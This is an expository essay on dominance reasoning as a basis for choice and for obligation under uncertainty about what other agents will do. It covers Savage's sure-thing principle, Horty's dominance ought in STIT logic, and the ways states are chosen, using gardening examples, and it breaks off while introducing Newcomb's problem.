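# Dominance reasoning as a rule for duty and choice when other agents' actions are uncertain

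## Acts, other agents' moves and what dominance means

Dominance reasoning is a way of comparing acts whose results depend partly on things outside the agent's control, especially what other agents do. One act dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the others do, and better in at least one case. Game theorists use dominance to identify moves a sensible player will avoid. Statisticians use it to rule out bad procedures before choosing among the rest. The philosopher John Horty brought it into ethics as the basis of a logic of what agents ought to do.

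To compare acts this way, we need to know only which acts are open, what the others might do, and how good each result would be. We don't need probabilities. But the comparison often leaves several acts undominated and gives no way to choose between them.

### The decision table

Suppose Nora and Omar share a bed of twelve seedlings. On a hot evening each of them must decide, without hearing from the other, whether to walk over and water it. One watering saves ten seedlings, a second makes no difference, and with no water at all the whole bed dies. Here are Nora's options, with the number of seedlings alive the next morning:

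| | Omar waters | Omar stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Nora waters | 10 | 10 |
| Nora stays home | 10 | 0 |

The rows are Nora's acts, the options open to her at that moment, and the columns are the states. Omar is the only other agent, so a state is his move. If a third neighbour had a key to the garden, a state would combine Omar's move with that neighbour's, and the table would have four columns. An act and a state together fix an outcome (who watered, what survived), and the number in the cell is the value of that outcome. Nora chooses only the row. Her choice does not influence the column, and she has no idea how likely either column is.

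The standard vocabulary for such tables comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Savage defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so two acts with the same consequence in every state are the same act. Game theorists usually write "strategy" instead, meaning a complete plan of play. When everyone moves once and at the same time, a strategy and an act are the same thing.

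Savage advises adding columns to the table when an agent would not know what her acts lead to even if she knew the state. Suppose Nora is unsure whether a double watering harms seedlings. Her table then needs four states, because double watering may be harmless or harmful whether or not Omar waters.

The other piece of advice is to describe outcomes finely enough that their value does not change from column to column. Savage's example is a person who can afford only one of a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic. If "owning the suit" were the outcome, its value would depend on whether the picnic turned out to be near water, which would make columns hard to compare. Savage instead treats buying the suit as an act, and the outcomes are experiences such as a swim with friends or an afternoon on a hot beach with a racket.

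### Dominating, strictly dominating, and being dominant

We can compare Nora's two acts one column at a time. If Omar waters, she gets 10 either way. If he stays home, she gets 10 by watering and 0 by staying home. Watering is never worse and is better in one state, so it dominates staying home. The dominance is not strict, because strict dominance requires a better result in every state, and the two acts tie when Omar waters.

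If a second watering would save the last two seedlings, the top left cell would be 12 and the other cells would stay the same. Watering would then save 12 seedlings rather than 10 in one column and 10 rather than 0 in the other, so it would strictly dominate staying home.

Suppose instead that the bed drains badly and a second watering drowns four of the ten, lowering the same cell to 6. Nora now does better to stay home if Omar waters (10 against 6) and to water if he stays home (10 against 0). Neither act dominates the other, so both are undominated, meaning that no available alternative dominates them. Neither is dominant, because a dominant act is at least as good as every alternative in every state.

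These last two notions are easy to confuse, partly because the words look so alike. Giacomo Bonanno's open textbook *Game Theory* compares calling an act "dominated" to calling it "worse", which raises the question of what it is worse than, and calling an act "dominant" to calling it "best", which is a claim about all the alternatives.

A third act shows the difference. Let Nora also have the option of watering in a hurry and treading on some of the plants, and keep the badly drained bed:

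| | Omar waters | Omar stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Nora waters with care | 6 | 10 |
| Nora waters in a hurry | 5 | 8 |
| Nora stays home | 10 | 0 |

Careful watering strictly dominates hurried watering, which is enough to rule hurried watering out. Staying home does not dominate hurried watering, because if Omar does not turn up, hurried watering yields 8 seedlings and staying home yields none. Careful watering and staying home are therefore both undominated, but neither is dominant. A standard classroom game, taught at the University of Warwick as "Bach or Stravinsky", has the same structure. Two people choose concerts separately and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The first player gets 2 if both pick Bach and 1 if both pick Stravinsky, so the better choice depends entirely on what the other person picks, and neither choice dominates the other.

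An act can even be undominated without being best in any state. Savage imagines a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl is best, because the cook gets a six-egg omelet with nothing extra to wash. If it is rotten, throwing it away is best. Using the saucer is never best, but it is better than using the bowl when the egg is rotten, and better than throwing the egg away when the egg is good, for anyone who thinks an extra egg is worth a dirty saucer. So neither alternative dominates using the saucer, which is probably what most cooks would do.

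Dominant acts do exist outside of textbook gardens. The best-known case is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bonanno works through an example with two oil companies bidding for a field that is worth $30 million to the first of them. Bids go up in steps of ten million, and ties go to the rival. The first company's net gain, in millions, is:

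| First company bids | Rival bids 10 | Rival bids 20 | Rival bids 30 | Rival bids 40 | Rival bids 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

A bid of 30 earns at least as much as any other bid in every column, so it is dominant. This is because the rival's bid sets the price, and the company's own bid only determines whether it buys at that price. If the company bids exactly what the field is worth, it buys whenever the price leaves a profit and never buys at a loss. William Vickrey proved the general result in 1961.

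A bid of 40 gives the same result as a bid of 30 in every column of the table, so it is dominant too. Several acts can be dominant, provided they are equivalent, but at most one can strictly dominate all the others. Dominance compares acts only within a column. A bid of 20 sometimes earns 20 and a bid of 30 sometimes earns nothing, but this is no objection to bidding 30, because the two results never occur against the same rival bid.

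The result also depends on what the bidder wants. Bonanno notes that it fails for a spiteful bidder who wants the winner to pay as much as possible if they lose the auction themselves. Such a bidder has a reason to push the price up. Dominance reasoning doesn't require probabilities, but a change in what the agent cares about can change which acts dominate.

### "Weak" and "strong"

Authors use different names for the same dominance relations. In this report, "dominates", with no adverb, means never worse and sometimes better. Bonanno and most game theorists call that weak dominance. Savage calls it strict dominance and ignores states with zero probability. Horty calls it strong dominance.

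| How act A compares with act B | Bonanno | Savage | Horty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better in every state | strictly dominates | no special term | no special term |
| Never worse, better in some state | weakly dominates | strictly dominates | strongly dominates |
| Never worse | weakly dominates or is equivalent | dominates | weakly dominates |

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Dominant Strategies*, the slides for their game theory course, say that an act "very weakly dominates" another when it is never worse, which is Horty's weak dominance. The course notes *Rationalizable strategies* contrast "strongly" with "weakly". Since "weakly" there means never worse and sometimes better, "strongly" must mean better in every case, which differs from Horty's use of the word.

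This confusion can change whether an act is permitted. In the first garden table, watering and staying home tie when Omar waters. A reader who took Horty's "strongly dominates" to mean better in every state would conclude that nothing dominates staying home, so Nora is free to do it. On Horty's definition, watering dominates staying home despite the tie, so staying home is ruled out.

### The sure-thing principle

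The most famous defence of this kind of reasoning is Savage's story about a businessman who is considering buying a property. He believes that the outcome of the next presidential election bears on whether it is a good buy. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and decides that he would. He reaches the same decision for the Democrat. Since he would buy in either event, he concludes that he should buy now, without knowing who will win.

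Savage named the idea the sure-thing principle. If a person would not prefer act f to act g on learning that an event B holds, or on learning that B does not hold, then the person does not prefer f to g now. Savage adds that if the person would definitely prefer g in one of the two cases, does not regard that case as virtually impossible, and would not prefer f in the other, then the person definitely prefers g now. These two clauses match the two halves of dominance, "never worse" and "sometimes better".

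The argument is attractive because the businessman reaches the same conclusion however likely he thinks the Republican is to win. Savage points out that two people with different probabilities will also agree on which acts dominate which, as long as they agree on what has probability zero. They must also agree on how good the outcomes are. Savage expected this to matter most in statistics, where agreement between people is much of the aim. Apart from the assumption that a person can rank acts consistently, Savage knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance."

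Savage also admitted that the principle settles a decision "all too seldom". Most purchases look good under one president and bad under the other.

The principle that has found such ready acceptance differs from the one usually called the "sure-thing principle" today. Savage thought the former too loose to serve as an axiom, because it refers to what a person would prefer on learning something, so he turned it into formal postulates. The second of these, P2, is the one that now usually goes by the name. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, observe that the businessman example illustrates P2 poorly because he compares two acts, while P2 involves four.

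Their example is a race between horses A, B and C. One bet pays $100 if A wins, and another pays $100 if B wins. Both bets are then changed to pay $100 if C wins as well. P2 requires a person who preferred the first bet before the change to prefer it afterwards, because the extra money is the same on both sides. Dominance does not imply this requirement, though it sounds reasonable. Neither bet dominates the other, before or after the change, since each pays in a state where the other does not. A person could therefore switch from one bet to the other without ever choosing a dominated act.

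So one can accept the businessman's reasoning and reject P2. Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, reads the original idea as reasoning by cases and proves that P2 is strictly stronger. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, find the dominance part in Savage's third postulate, which says roughly that the ranking of outcomes stays the same whichever event occurs. They prove that, for anyone with a complete and consistent ranking of acts, this postulate is equivalent to a form of state-by-state dominance. They also report a widely held view that P2 is the contentious requirement and state-by-state dominance is essentially uncontroversial.

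Baccelli and Hartmann question the second half of that view. If a person's ranking of outcomes changes with the state, the third postulate fails for that person, and so does dominance. The bathing suit and the racket are an everyday example. Savage's solution, to describe the outcomes in finer detail, seems right for picnics, but it is less clear whether it always works. Still, this doubt is much narrower than the one about P2, and a person can set it aside for a table like Nora's, where a live seedling is the same outcome whoever watered it.

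### From choice to obligation

An obligation is something that an agent must do or bring about, and an act is permitted when none of the agent's obligations rules it out. The obvious way to extend dominance from choosing well to obligation is to forbid dominated acts. Under this rule, Nora must water the bed in the first table. She must not water the badly drained bed in a hurry, but she may water it with care or stay home.

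In decision theory, eliminating dominated acts is usually only the first step. The review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) states that an agent who is totally ignorant of the state should never choose a dominated act, and then discusses how to rank the acts that remain. Abraham Wald, the statistician who made dominance central to his field, likewise listed the possible states, eliminated the dominated procedures, and then used a further criterion to choose one of the rest.

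Horty's theory, as *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) describes it, derives an agent's obligations from what the undominated acts bring about and adds no further criterion for choosing among those acts. The resulting duties are modest. Suppose Nora stays home instead of going to the badly drained bed, Omar happens to stay home too, and all twelve seedlings die. Nora has not chosen a dominated act. Whether she has failed in a duty depends on what may be required of an agent who knows every move the others could make but not how likely each one is.

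## How undominated acts become obligations

In 1996, John Horty published the theory that explains how undominated acts become obligations, which he later expanded into a book, *Agency and deontic logic* (Horty 2001). Deontic logicians, who study the logic of obligation and permission, had often assumed that saying an agent ought to do something is the same as saying it ought to be the case that the agent does it. Horty argues that this is a mistake and instead models duty on choice under uncertainty.

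### Histories, acts and "sees to it that"

The theory treats time as a single past with a branching future. A history is one complete path through time. On Nora's hot evening, many histories pass through the same moment. In some she waters the bed, in some Omar does, and in some it hails at midnight, but they all share the same past. The philosopher Paul McNamara explains in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* that statements about an open future are neither true nor false at a given moment. For example, "The bed will survive" is true on some histories through the moment and false on others. A statement is settled if it is true on every history through the moment.

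An act is a set of histories. Nora's options divide the histories through the moment into groups that do not overlap. If she waters, she confines the future to the histories in which she waters, but she cannot pick out one of them. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) lists two conditions on these groups. First, an act cannot separate histories that part only later, so if two histories stay together until next May, no act of Nora's tonight can include one and exclude the other. Second, agents who choose at the same moment choose independently, so every combination of their acts contains at least one history, which means that no cell of the decision table is empty.

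An agent sees to it that A when A is true on every history in the act she performs. If Nora waters the first bed, the one with good drainage, she sees to it that ten seedlings survive, because ten survive whatever Omar does. If she stays home and Omar waters, ten also survive, but Nora has not seen to it that they do.

This is a demanding idea of agency. McNamara imagines someone who aims a gun, pulls the trigger and hits the victim, when a gust of wind could have knocked the bullet off course but none came. Because the act did not guarantee the hit, the shooter did not see to it that the bullet struck. "This smacks of getting away with murder," McNamara writes. It matters for duty because in Horty's theory every duty is a duty to see to something. So no one can have a duty to bring about something a stray gust could prevent, though a person can still have a duty not to pull the trigger.

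Under this definition, Nora also sees to it that two and two make four, since that is true on every history in every act. A stricter "deliberative" version also requires that A not already be settled. Horty builds the ought on the first version, and so does *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), because it leads to a simpler logic.

### Ranking acts state by state

Each history has a value, a number for how good that whole course of events is, which is the same for every agent and at every moment. These values can be used to rank acts, but it is too cautious to call an act better only when each of its histories is at least as good as every history in the alternative. *Session 10*, a set of course notes from Bochum, gives the example of a student who can study or slack while an administrator decides whether the examiner will be hard or easy. Suppose studying earns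 60 marks from the hard examiner and 90 from the easy one, and slacking earns 40 and 70. Studying earns 20 marks more with either examiner, yet this test does not rank studying above slacking, because slacking for the easy examiner earns more than studying for the hard one (70 against 60).

Horty therefore compares acts one state at a time. Let K and L be two acts and S a state, meaning the set of histories in which the other agents make a particular combination of moves. The histories in both K and S make up one cell of the decision table.

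- L is at least as good as K when, in each state S, every history in L's cell is worth at least as much as every history in K's cell.
- L dominates K when L is at least as good as K, and K is not at least as good as L.

Every cell in Nora's tables held one number, but in a branching future a cell can contain many histories with different values, because tonight's choices do not settle everything. McNamara notices that, oddly, if the histories in some cell differ in value, the act is not even as good as itself.

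The oddity can remove a duty. Suppose that hail might destroy the well-drained bed at midnight, no matter who has watered it. In the column where Omar waters, Nora's watering may now end with no seedlings and her staying home may end with ten. Watering is then no longer at least as good as staying home in that column, so it no longer dominates. Counting the weather as part of the state would restore the dominance, but Horty's states contain only the moves of other agents.

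### From undominated acts to an ought

Under the dominance ought, an agent with finitely many acts ought to see to it that A exactly when A is true on every history in every undominated act.

For the badly drained bed, Nora's undominated acts are careful watering and staying home. Her duties are what those two acts have in common. She would tread on plants if she watered in a hurry, but she treads on none in either undominated act, so she ought to see to it that she treads on no plants. She has no duty to see to it that any seedlings survive, because she breaks no duty by staying home, and they all die if Omar stays home too.

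An undominated act is permitted but not necessarily obligatory. Careful watering is undominated, but "Nora ought to water with care" is false, because staying home is also undominated and involves no watering. An undominated act becomes a duty when it is the only undominated act, as watering is in the first garden table.

A duty can also leave the agent a choice of how to fulfil it. *Session 10* has Rick and Morty inviting people to a party, where it would be good for both A and B to come. Each of them can send one invitation or none:

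| | Morty invites A | Morty invites B | Morty slacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rick invites A | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Rick invites B | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Rick slacks | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Inviting A and inviting B each dominate slacking, but neither dominates the other. So Rick ought to see to it that he invites A or B, but he has no duty to invite either one in particular.

### The Gambler

Horty's main argument against the older view is a case about gambling. An agent has $5 and can keep it or stake it on a coin coming up heads. At the same moment, another person is putting the coin on a table under a cup, and chooses which side faces up. Assume that money is all that matters:

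| | Other person chooses heads | Other person chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the $5 | 5 | 5 |

Gambling is better in one state and keeping the money is better in the other. Both acts are undominated, so the agent has no duty to gamble and no duty to refrain.

On the older view, by contrast, it ought to be that A when A is true on all the best histories. On the best history here, the agent gambles and wins, so it ought to be that she gambles. If her duties are whatever it ought to be that she does, she has a duty to gamble. She would still have that duty in the *Session 10* version, where a lost gamble is worth −20 and refraining is worth 5. Bartha (2002), in a review also titled *Agency and Deontic Logic*, finds it "doubly strange" that the conclusion holds whatever the probabilities are.

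Horty needs the Gambler case because he thinks an older objection, from the philosopher Peter Geach, fails. Geach pointed out that Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred. If duties were just facts about what ought to be, Fred could not have a duty to dance with Ginger unless she had one to dance with him. Horty replies that "Fred sees to it that they dance" and "Ginger sees to it that they dance" are different statements, and either can be true without the other. The view Geach criticized can therefore allow one of them to have the duty without the other, but the same reply does not answer the Gambler case.

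Both reviewers found weak points in the gambling case. McNamara questions the inference that the agent's gambling ought to be because her winning ought to be and she cannot win without gambling. This assumes that whatever is necessary for something that ought to be also ought to be, which many deontic logicians doubt. Someone who rejects this assumption could keep the older view and deny that it requires gambling. Bartha objects that the values are supposed to measure how good a history is overall, but $10 for the gambler is a loss for the bookie. If both count equally, all the outcomes are equally good. Bartha suggests a different example, about whether to allow research that might provide cheap energy for everyone or might end in a nuclear disaster.

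That story seems to answer the problem of the bookie. McNamara's point is harder to answer, but it concerns the argument against the older view. It does not affect Horty's own verdict on the Gambler, because that verdict depends only on the table.

Changing the payoffs shows what creates a duty. Keeping the money is worth 5 throughout:

| Gamble pays on heads | Gamble pays on tails | What the agent ought to do |
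|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | No duty either way |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | No duty either way |
| 10 | 4.99 | No duty either way |
| 10 | 5 | Gamble |
| 5 | 0 | Keep the money |

Raising the prize to $1 million creates no duty to gamble, because the agent still gets less than $5 on tails, but raising the payoff on tails from $4.99 to $5 does. Most people would risk $5 for $1 million unless they thought heads very unlikely. Horty deliberately leaves out such judgments of likelihood because, McNamara reports, he believes that probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless, especially when they concern what other agents will choose.

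### How few duties survive

The same caution rules out duties that nearly everyone accepts. McNamara describes someone who has an obligation to be somewhere and can get there only by car. At each intersection, another driver could run the light and kill them. Staying home would be better if that happened, so driving does not dominate staying home, and under Horty's test the person has no duty to keep the appointment. McNamara adds that the driver does not know the numerical probabilities. People often have duties despite this sort of ignorance, so Horty's test leaves them with "far too few".

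Horty's book also defines conditional duties, which may help a little. Given that the other drivers stop at red lights, driving dominates staying home, so the person ought to drive. But dominance cannot settle whether it is safe to assume that the others will stop. McNamara accepts that the theory may well be right for agents who know nothing about what the others will do. Drivers rely on something more, and until we know what it is, we cannot tell whether an account of it should build on Horty's theory or do without it. This is the most damaging objection to the theory as an account of everyday duty.

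### When every act is dominated

The short definition fails when there are infinitely many acts. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and whoever names the larger one wins. Naming 8 is never worse than naming 7, and it is better if the other player names 7, because it turns a tie into a win. So 8 dominates 7, 9 dominates 8, and so on, which leaves no undominated act. "True on every history in every undominated act" then holds of any statement, because there is no such act to provide a counterexample, and the player would have both a duty to name 7 and a duty not to name it.

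Horty's general clause avoids this by looking at the acts that fail to guarantee A. An agent ought to see to it that A exactly when, for every available act K that does not guarantee A, there is another available act L such that:

1. L dominates K;
2. L guarantees A;
3. every act that is at least as good as L also guarantees A.

Let A be "the player names a number above 1,000". Naming 1,001 guarantees A and dominates every act that does not, namely naming any number up to 1,000. Every act at least as good as naming 1,001 also guarantees A, since the only such acts are naming 1,001 or a larger number. So the player ought to name a number above 1,000, even though a larger number dominates every such choice.

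Bartha gives a rough version of the rule that omits the third condition. That version is enough when there are finitely many acts, but in the number game it would give the player conflicting duties. Every odd number is dominated by the even number after it, so she would have a duty to name an even number. By the same reasoning, she would have a duty to name an odd one. The third condition rules out both duties, because for every even number there is a larger odd number, and for every odd number there is a larger even one.

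For any number, whether 1,000 or a million, the player ought to name a higher one, so she has a duty not to name that number. She can fulfil any finite set of these duties, but she cannot fulfil them all. Whatever she says, she breaks one, so no act is permitted.

That seems too demanding, especially when the stakes are small. Suppose Nora can run a sprinkler for any length of time short of an hour. Each extra fraction of a second helps the seedlings a little, but a full hour floods the bed. However long she runs it, slightly longer would have been better. So the rule forbids her from stopping a thousandth of a second before the hour, and also from leaving the sprinkler off. It does not distinguish between the two, although the first deprives the seedlings of a few drops and the second kills them.

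The rule is therefore too harsh as a basis for blame in these cases, and a defender would need a further standard for when an act is good enough. It works better as guidance. Under it, Nora should run the sprinkler for more than 59 minutes, whereas a rule requiring her to choose the best act would give her no guidance.

The problem also disappears when there are finitely many acts. If an act is dominated, we can move to one that dominates it, and repeat. These moves never return to an earlier act, so they must end at an undominated one. Real sprinklers and real players have finitely many acts, because a sprinkler's dial has a limited number of settings and a player has limited time to say a number.

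### What follows from the definition

The dominance ought obeys a set of rules that van Berkel and Lyon (2019) give as axioms in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*. Duties combine, so if Nora ought to see to it that the bed is wet and ought to see to it that the gate is shut, she ought to see to both. Her duties at a moment are also the same on every history through that moment, so whether she ought to water the bed does not depend on what Omar then does.

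Duties cannot conflict, even between agents. Every agent with finitely many acts has at least one that fulfils all their duties. Because agents choose independently, every combination of such acts is possible, so Omar can never have a duty that he can fulfil only if Nora neglects hers. Philosophers who think real moral dilemmas exist will see this as a defect.

Other consequences look strange. Whatever follows from a duty is also a duty, so if Nora ought to water the bed, she ought to water it or dig it up. Deontic logicians call this Ross's paradox, and the usual example is about posting a letter or burning it. It is fairly harmless here, because Nora would still break her duty to water the bed if she dug it up without watering it.

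Whatever is settled is also obligatory. It is settled that someone planted the seedlings in spring, so Nora ought to see to it that someone planted them in spring. She cannot fail to fulfil this duty, and nobody would normally call it a duty. One could count only duties whose content is not yet settled, but then some things that follow from a duty would not be duties.

### Ten readings of "ought implies can"

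Many philosophers hold that an agent can only have a duty to do what she is able to do, a principle usually credited to Kant. Horty's theory includes a version of this principle. When there are finitely many acts, at least one is undominated, and that act guarantees everything the agent ought to see to, so she can fulfil all her duties with a single act. In the number game, she can fulfil each duty separately, but no single act fulfils them all.

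What "can" should mean is disputed. Van Berkel and Lyon, in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, a paper written for the 2020 DEON conference on deontic logic, collect ten readings from the literature and work out which ones imply which:

| Reading of "can" | If an agent ought to bring about A, then |
|---|---|
| Logical possibility | she has no duty to bring about the opposite of A |
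| Actual possibility | A can still come about |
| Ability | one of her acts guarantees A |
| Violability | A can still fail to come about |
| Refrainability | she can choose not to see to A |
| Opportunity | A can still come about and can still fail to |
| Ability and opportunity | one of her acts guarantees A, and A can still fail to come about |
| Control | one of her acts guarantees A and another guarantees its opposite |
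| Normatively can | it ought to be possible for A to come about |
| Normatively able | she ought to have an act that guarantees A |

Horty's theory gives the ability reading. The claim that the seedlings were planted last spring passes that test, since every act open to Nora tonight "guarantees" that it is true, but it fails the violability requirement because nothing can now make it false.

In the first garden table, Nora ought to see to it that ten seedlings survive. She can guarantee this by watering, and the seedlings can still die if both she and Omar stay home, so her duty passes the test of ability and opportunity. It fails the test of control, because she has no act that guarantees the seedlings die. If she stays home, Omar may still save them. On the control reading, Nora has no duty to save the seedlings, simply because somebody else might. That is hard to believe, and van Berkel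 and Lyon themselves call the reading "perhaps too strong".

To compare the readings, van Berkel and Lyon start with a basic logic of agency and duty, add four optional conditions in every combination, and order the sixteen resulting systems by strength, with Horty's logic the strongest. They then find, for each reading, the weakest system in which it holds. Anyone who accepts the ability reading must also accept the logical and actual possibility readings. The "normatively able" reading neither implies any of these three nor follows from them.

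The results for violability, refrainability, opportunity and control are less informative. These readings fail for plain dominance duties, so van Berkel and Lyon define narrower kinds of duty that include the missing condition. A duty of the narrowest kind exists only if the agent has an act that guarantees its violation, so the control reading holds largely by definition. Van Berkel and Lyon acknowledge that readers may find this solution ad hoc.

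None of the ten readings requires the agent to know which of her acts would fulfil her obligation. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe a bettor who must guess which side of a hidden coin is facing up. One of the two bets is certain to win, so she ought to win and, in Horty's sense, she can. But she cannot tell which bet it is.

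## Which facts about other agents are held fixed

In the garden tables, the columns were Omar's moves, and Nora's choice had no influence on them. Dominance reasoning relies heavily on that assumption. Without it, the dominant act may leave the agent worse off. There is also often more than one way to define the states that the columns represent, and an act can dominate in one table and not in another, so someone has to decide what the states are before applying dominance.

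### When an act changes the other agent's move

Suppose a thief is taking seedlings from gardens on Nora's street. Nora can put up a camera, but its post takes the place of one of her twelve seedlings. If the thief comes, Nora loses eight. This is how many she has left:

| | Thief comes | Thief stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Nora puts up a camera | 3 | 11 |
| Nora does without | 4 | 12 |

In each column, Nora has one more seedling without a camera than with one, so not putting one up strictly dominates putting one up. But if the thief avoids gardens with cameras and robs the others, Nora will have 11 seedlings with a camera and 4 without one. Dominance reasoning doesn't compare these two outcomes, because they are in different columns.

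Bribes and threats raise the same problem. Paying a bribe leaves the payer poorer whether or not the official grants the permit, so refusing dominates paying, even if the official grants permits only to people who pay. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a similar example, in which a student draws up a table with the columns "will pass" and "won't pass". Skipping the work is more fun in both columns, so it dominates studying. The chapter rejects this table unless the student is sure that studying doesn't affect the chance of passing.

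One way to repair Nora's table is to let the columns describe how the thief responds to cameras, which her choice does not alter:

| | Thief comes regardless | Thief avoids cameras | Thief never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora puts up a camera | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Nora does without | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Now neither act dominates the other, and what Nora should do depends on what kind of thief she faces. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, redraw a table about smoking in much the same way. If the columns are "you will get cancer" and "you won't", smoking dominates for anyone who enjoys it. If they are "smoking causes cancer" and "it doesn't", smoking is better only in the second column. The new table doesn't settle whether to smoke, but it shows that the answer depends on whether smoking causes cancer.

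### What independence requires

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes three kinds of independence. Two propositions are logically independent if every combination of their truth and falsity is possible. They are probabilistically independent, for a given person, if supposing one true does not change how likely that person thinks the other is. They are causally independent if neither influences whether the other is true.

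Nora's camera and the thief's visit are logically independent, because a bold thief might rob a garden with a camera and a lazy one might pass by a garden without one. Dominance reasoning still misled her, so logical independence isn't enough to make it reliable. Horty also assumes that if the agent had chosen differently, the others would still have made the same moves. For example, if Omar waters the bed while Nora stays home, he would have watered it even if she had come. We need this assumption to read down a column of the table and learn what each of Nora's acts would have led to.

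Horty assumes this because the choices are simultaneous. Omar cannot react to a choice Nora is making at the same instant, whereas the thief arrives later and sees the camera. The thief's visit is therefore not part of the state when Nora decides about the camera. Nobody else is choosing at that moment, so there is only one state, in which a camera leads to 3 or 11 seedlings and doing without leads to 4 or 12. Neither act is at least as good as the other, so Horty's theory does not give Nora a mistaken duty to do without a camera, but it also gives her no duty to put one up.

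### What Omar does and what he might do

Even when Omar's move is independent of Nora's, we have to decide whether to judge her act by the move he actually makes or by all the moves he might make. Horty distinguishes two versions of act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. On the orthodox version, an act is right if no alternative would have had a better result, given what the other agents actually do. On the dominance version, an act is right if it is undominated, given everything the others might do.

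Suppose Nora stays home, Omar waters the well-drained bed, and ten seedlings survive. Nora acted rightly on the orthodox version, because no more seedlings would have survived if she had watered it too. But on the dominance version she acted wrongly, because watering dominates staying home.

An act can also be right on the dominance version but wrong on the orthodox version. Suppose Nora waters the badly drained bed with care and Omar waters it too. Her act is right on the dominance version because it is undominated. It is wrong on the orthodox version because ten seedlings would have survived instead of six if she had stayed home.

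The orthodox version fits the utilitarian idea that results are what matter. Nora's evening at home harmed no seedlings and saved her a walk. Howard Sobel defended this way of judging acts in 1968, arguing that we cannot work out what act utilitarianism requires without assumptions about what other agents will do.

The case for the dominance version is that Nora has to choose without knowing Omar's move. If it is not yet true or false that he will water, even a perfectly informed adviser could not give her the orthodox verdict. And by staying home she risked losing the whole bed, when at best she would do as well as if she had watered.

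McNamara suggests that Horty's distinction may explain why people waver over cases of moral luck, in which the rightness of an act seems to depend on what someone else independently chose. Horty later combined the two versions in a single theory that judges an act from the standpoint of a particular moment. Nora's staying home is wrong from the moment of choice or any earlier one, but right from a later moment when Omar has watered.

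This seems a sensible division, but only one of the two standpoints can guide a choice. A duty that depends on what Omar is doing at the same instant can't help Nora decide, because she would learn of it too late. The later standpoint is better for asking whether anything was lost, and even then a neighbour could fairly tell Nora she had been lucky.

### Coin tosses, hail and later moves

Horty offers his restriction of states to other agents' choices as a first approximation. It makes some duties depend on whether a person or a coin produces a result. Suppose a player can bet or decline, and her winnings also depend on which side of a coin faces up:

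| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | 10 | 5 |
| Decline | 7 | 4 |

If another person chooses the side, betting strictly dominates declining, and the player ought to bet. If someone tosses the coin instead, heads and tails are no longer separate states, so we have to compare all the results of betting with all the results of declining. Since betting may yield 5 and declining may yield 7, betting no longer dominates, and the player no longer has a duty to bet. It is hard to see why the toss should make this difference.

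Paul Bartha removes the difference by counting some chance events as part of the state. He limits this to well-understood devices such as coins, dice and cards, because their probabilities are clear. The event must also behave like another agent's simultaneous move. It must happen at the moment of choice, each of its results must be possible with each act, and its actual result must be the same as it would have been whatever the agent did. If the player declines and the coin lands heads, we can say that she would have won 10 if she had bet, because the same toss would have taken place.

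In one version of the Gambler case, the agent tosses the coin herself, and only if she gambles. If she declines, there is no toss, so no history contains both "she declines" and "the coin lands heads". There is also no result to hold fixed when we ask what would have happened if she had gambled. Nothing about an untossed fair coin seems to settle how it would land, so it is doubtful that we can use the columns "the coin would land heads if tossed" and "the coin would land tails if tossed". We used similar columns for the thief who avoids cameras, but a thief may already have a policy about cameras. Bartha instead gives each outcome a chance that depends on the act and the state. Winning has a chance of one half if she gambles and zero if she declines. Dominance reasoning doesn't take these chances into account, so the agent needs a rule that does.

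Bartha's extension does not restore the duty that Nora lost when hail threatened the well-drained bed. Hail is not a gaming device, and it falls at midnight, hours after Nora has chosen. We could relax the restriction to gaming devices, since dominance does not need the probability of hail. But the restriction on timing follows from how states are defined in branching time. Histories in different states must divide at the moment of choice, and histories with and without hail may not divide until midnight.

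Other people's later choices raise the same problem. Suppose that the thief never notices cameras and decides at midnight, on a whim, whether to come. If Nora used a camera, she would lose a seedling and the camera would protect nothing. But the thief's decision comes too late to be part of the state, so under Horty's theory she has no duty to do without a camera.

The decision theorist James Joyce would include everything outside the agent's control in the state, including later choices and events. Bartha objects that this is harmless only when the later choice does not depend on what the agent does now. Joyce's approach would be safe with the whimsical thief, but it would bring back the original mistake with the thief who avoids cameras. So before drawing the table, we would have to know which later choices depend on the agent's act. The branching tree does not provide this information,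 because the thief's decisions with and without Nora's camera are on different branches, and nothing in the tree marks two choices on different branches as the same move.

### Newcomb's problem

Unlike Omar, the thief who avoids cameras responds to what Nora does. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a case, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, that is harder to classify because the other agent's move is strongly correlated with the act but not influenced by it.

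You face two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains either $1 million or nothing, and you cannot see which. You may take both boxes or only the second. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted your choice, and put the million in the second box only if it predicted you would take that box alone.

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
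| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

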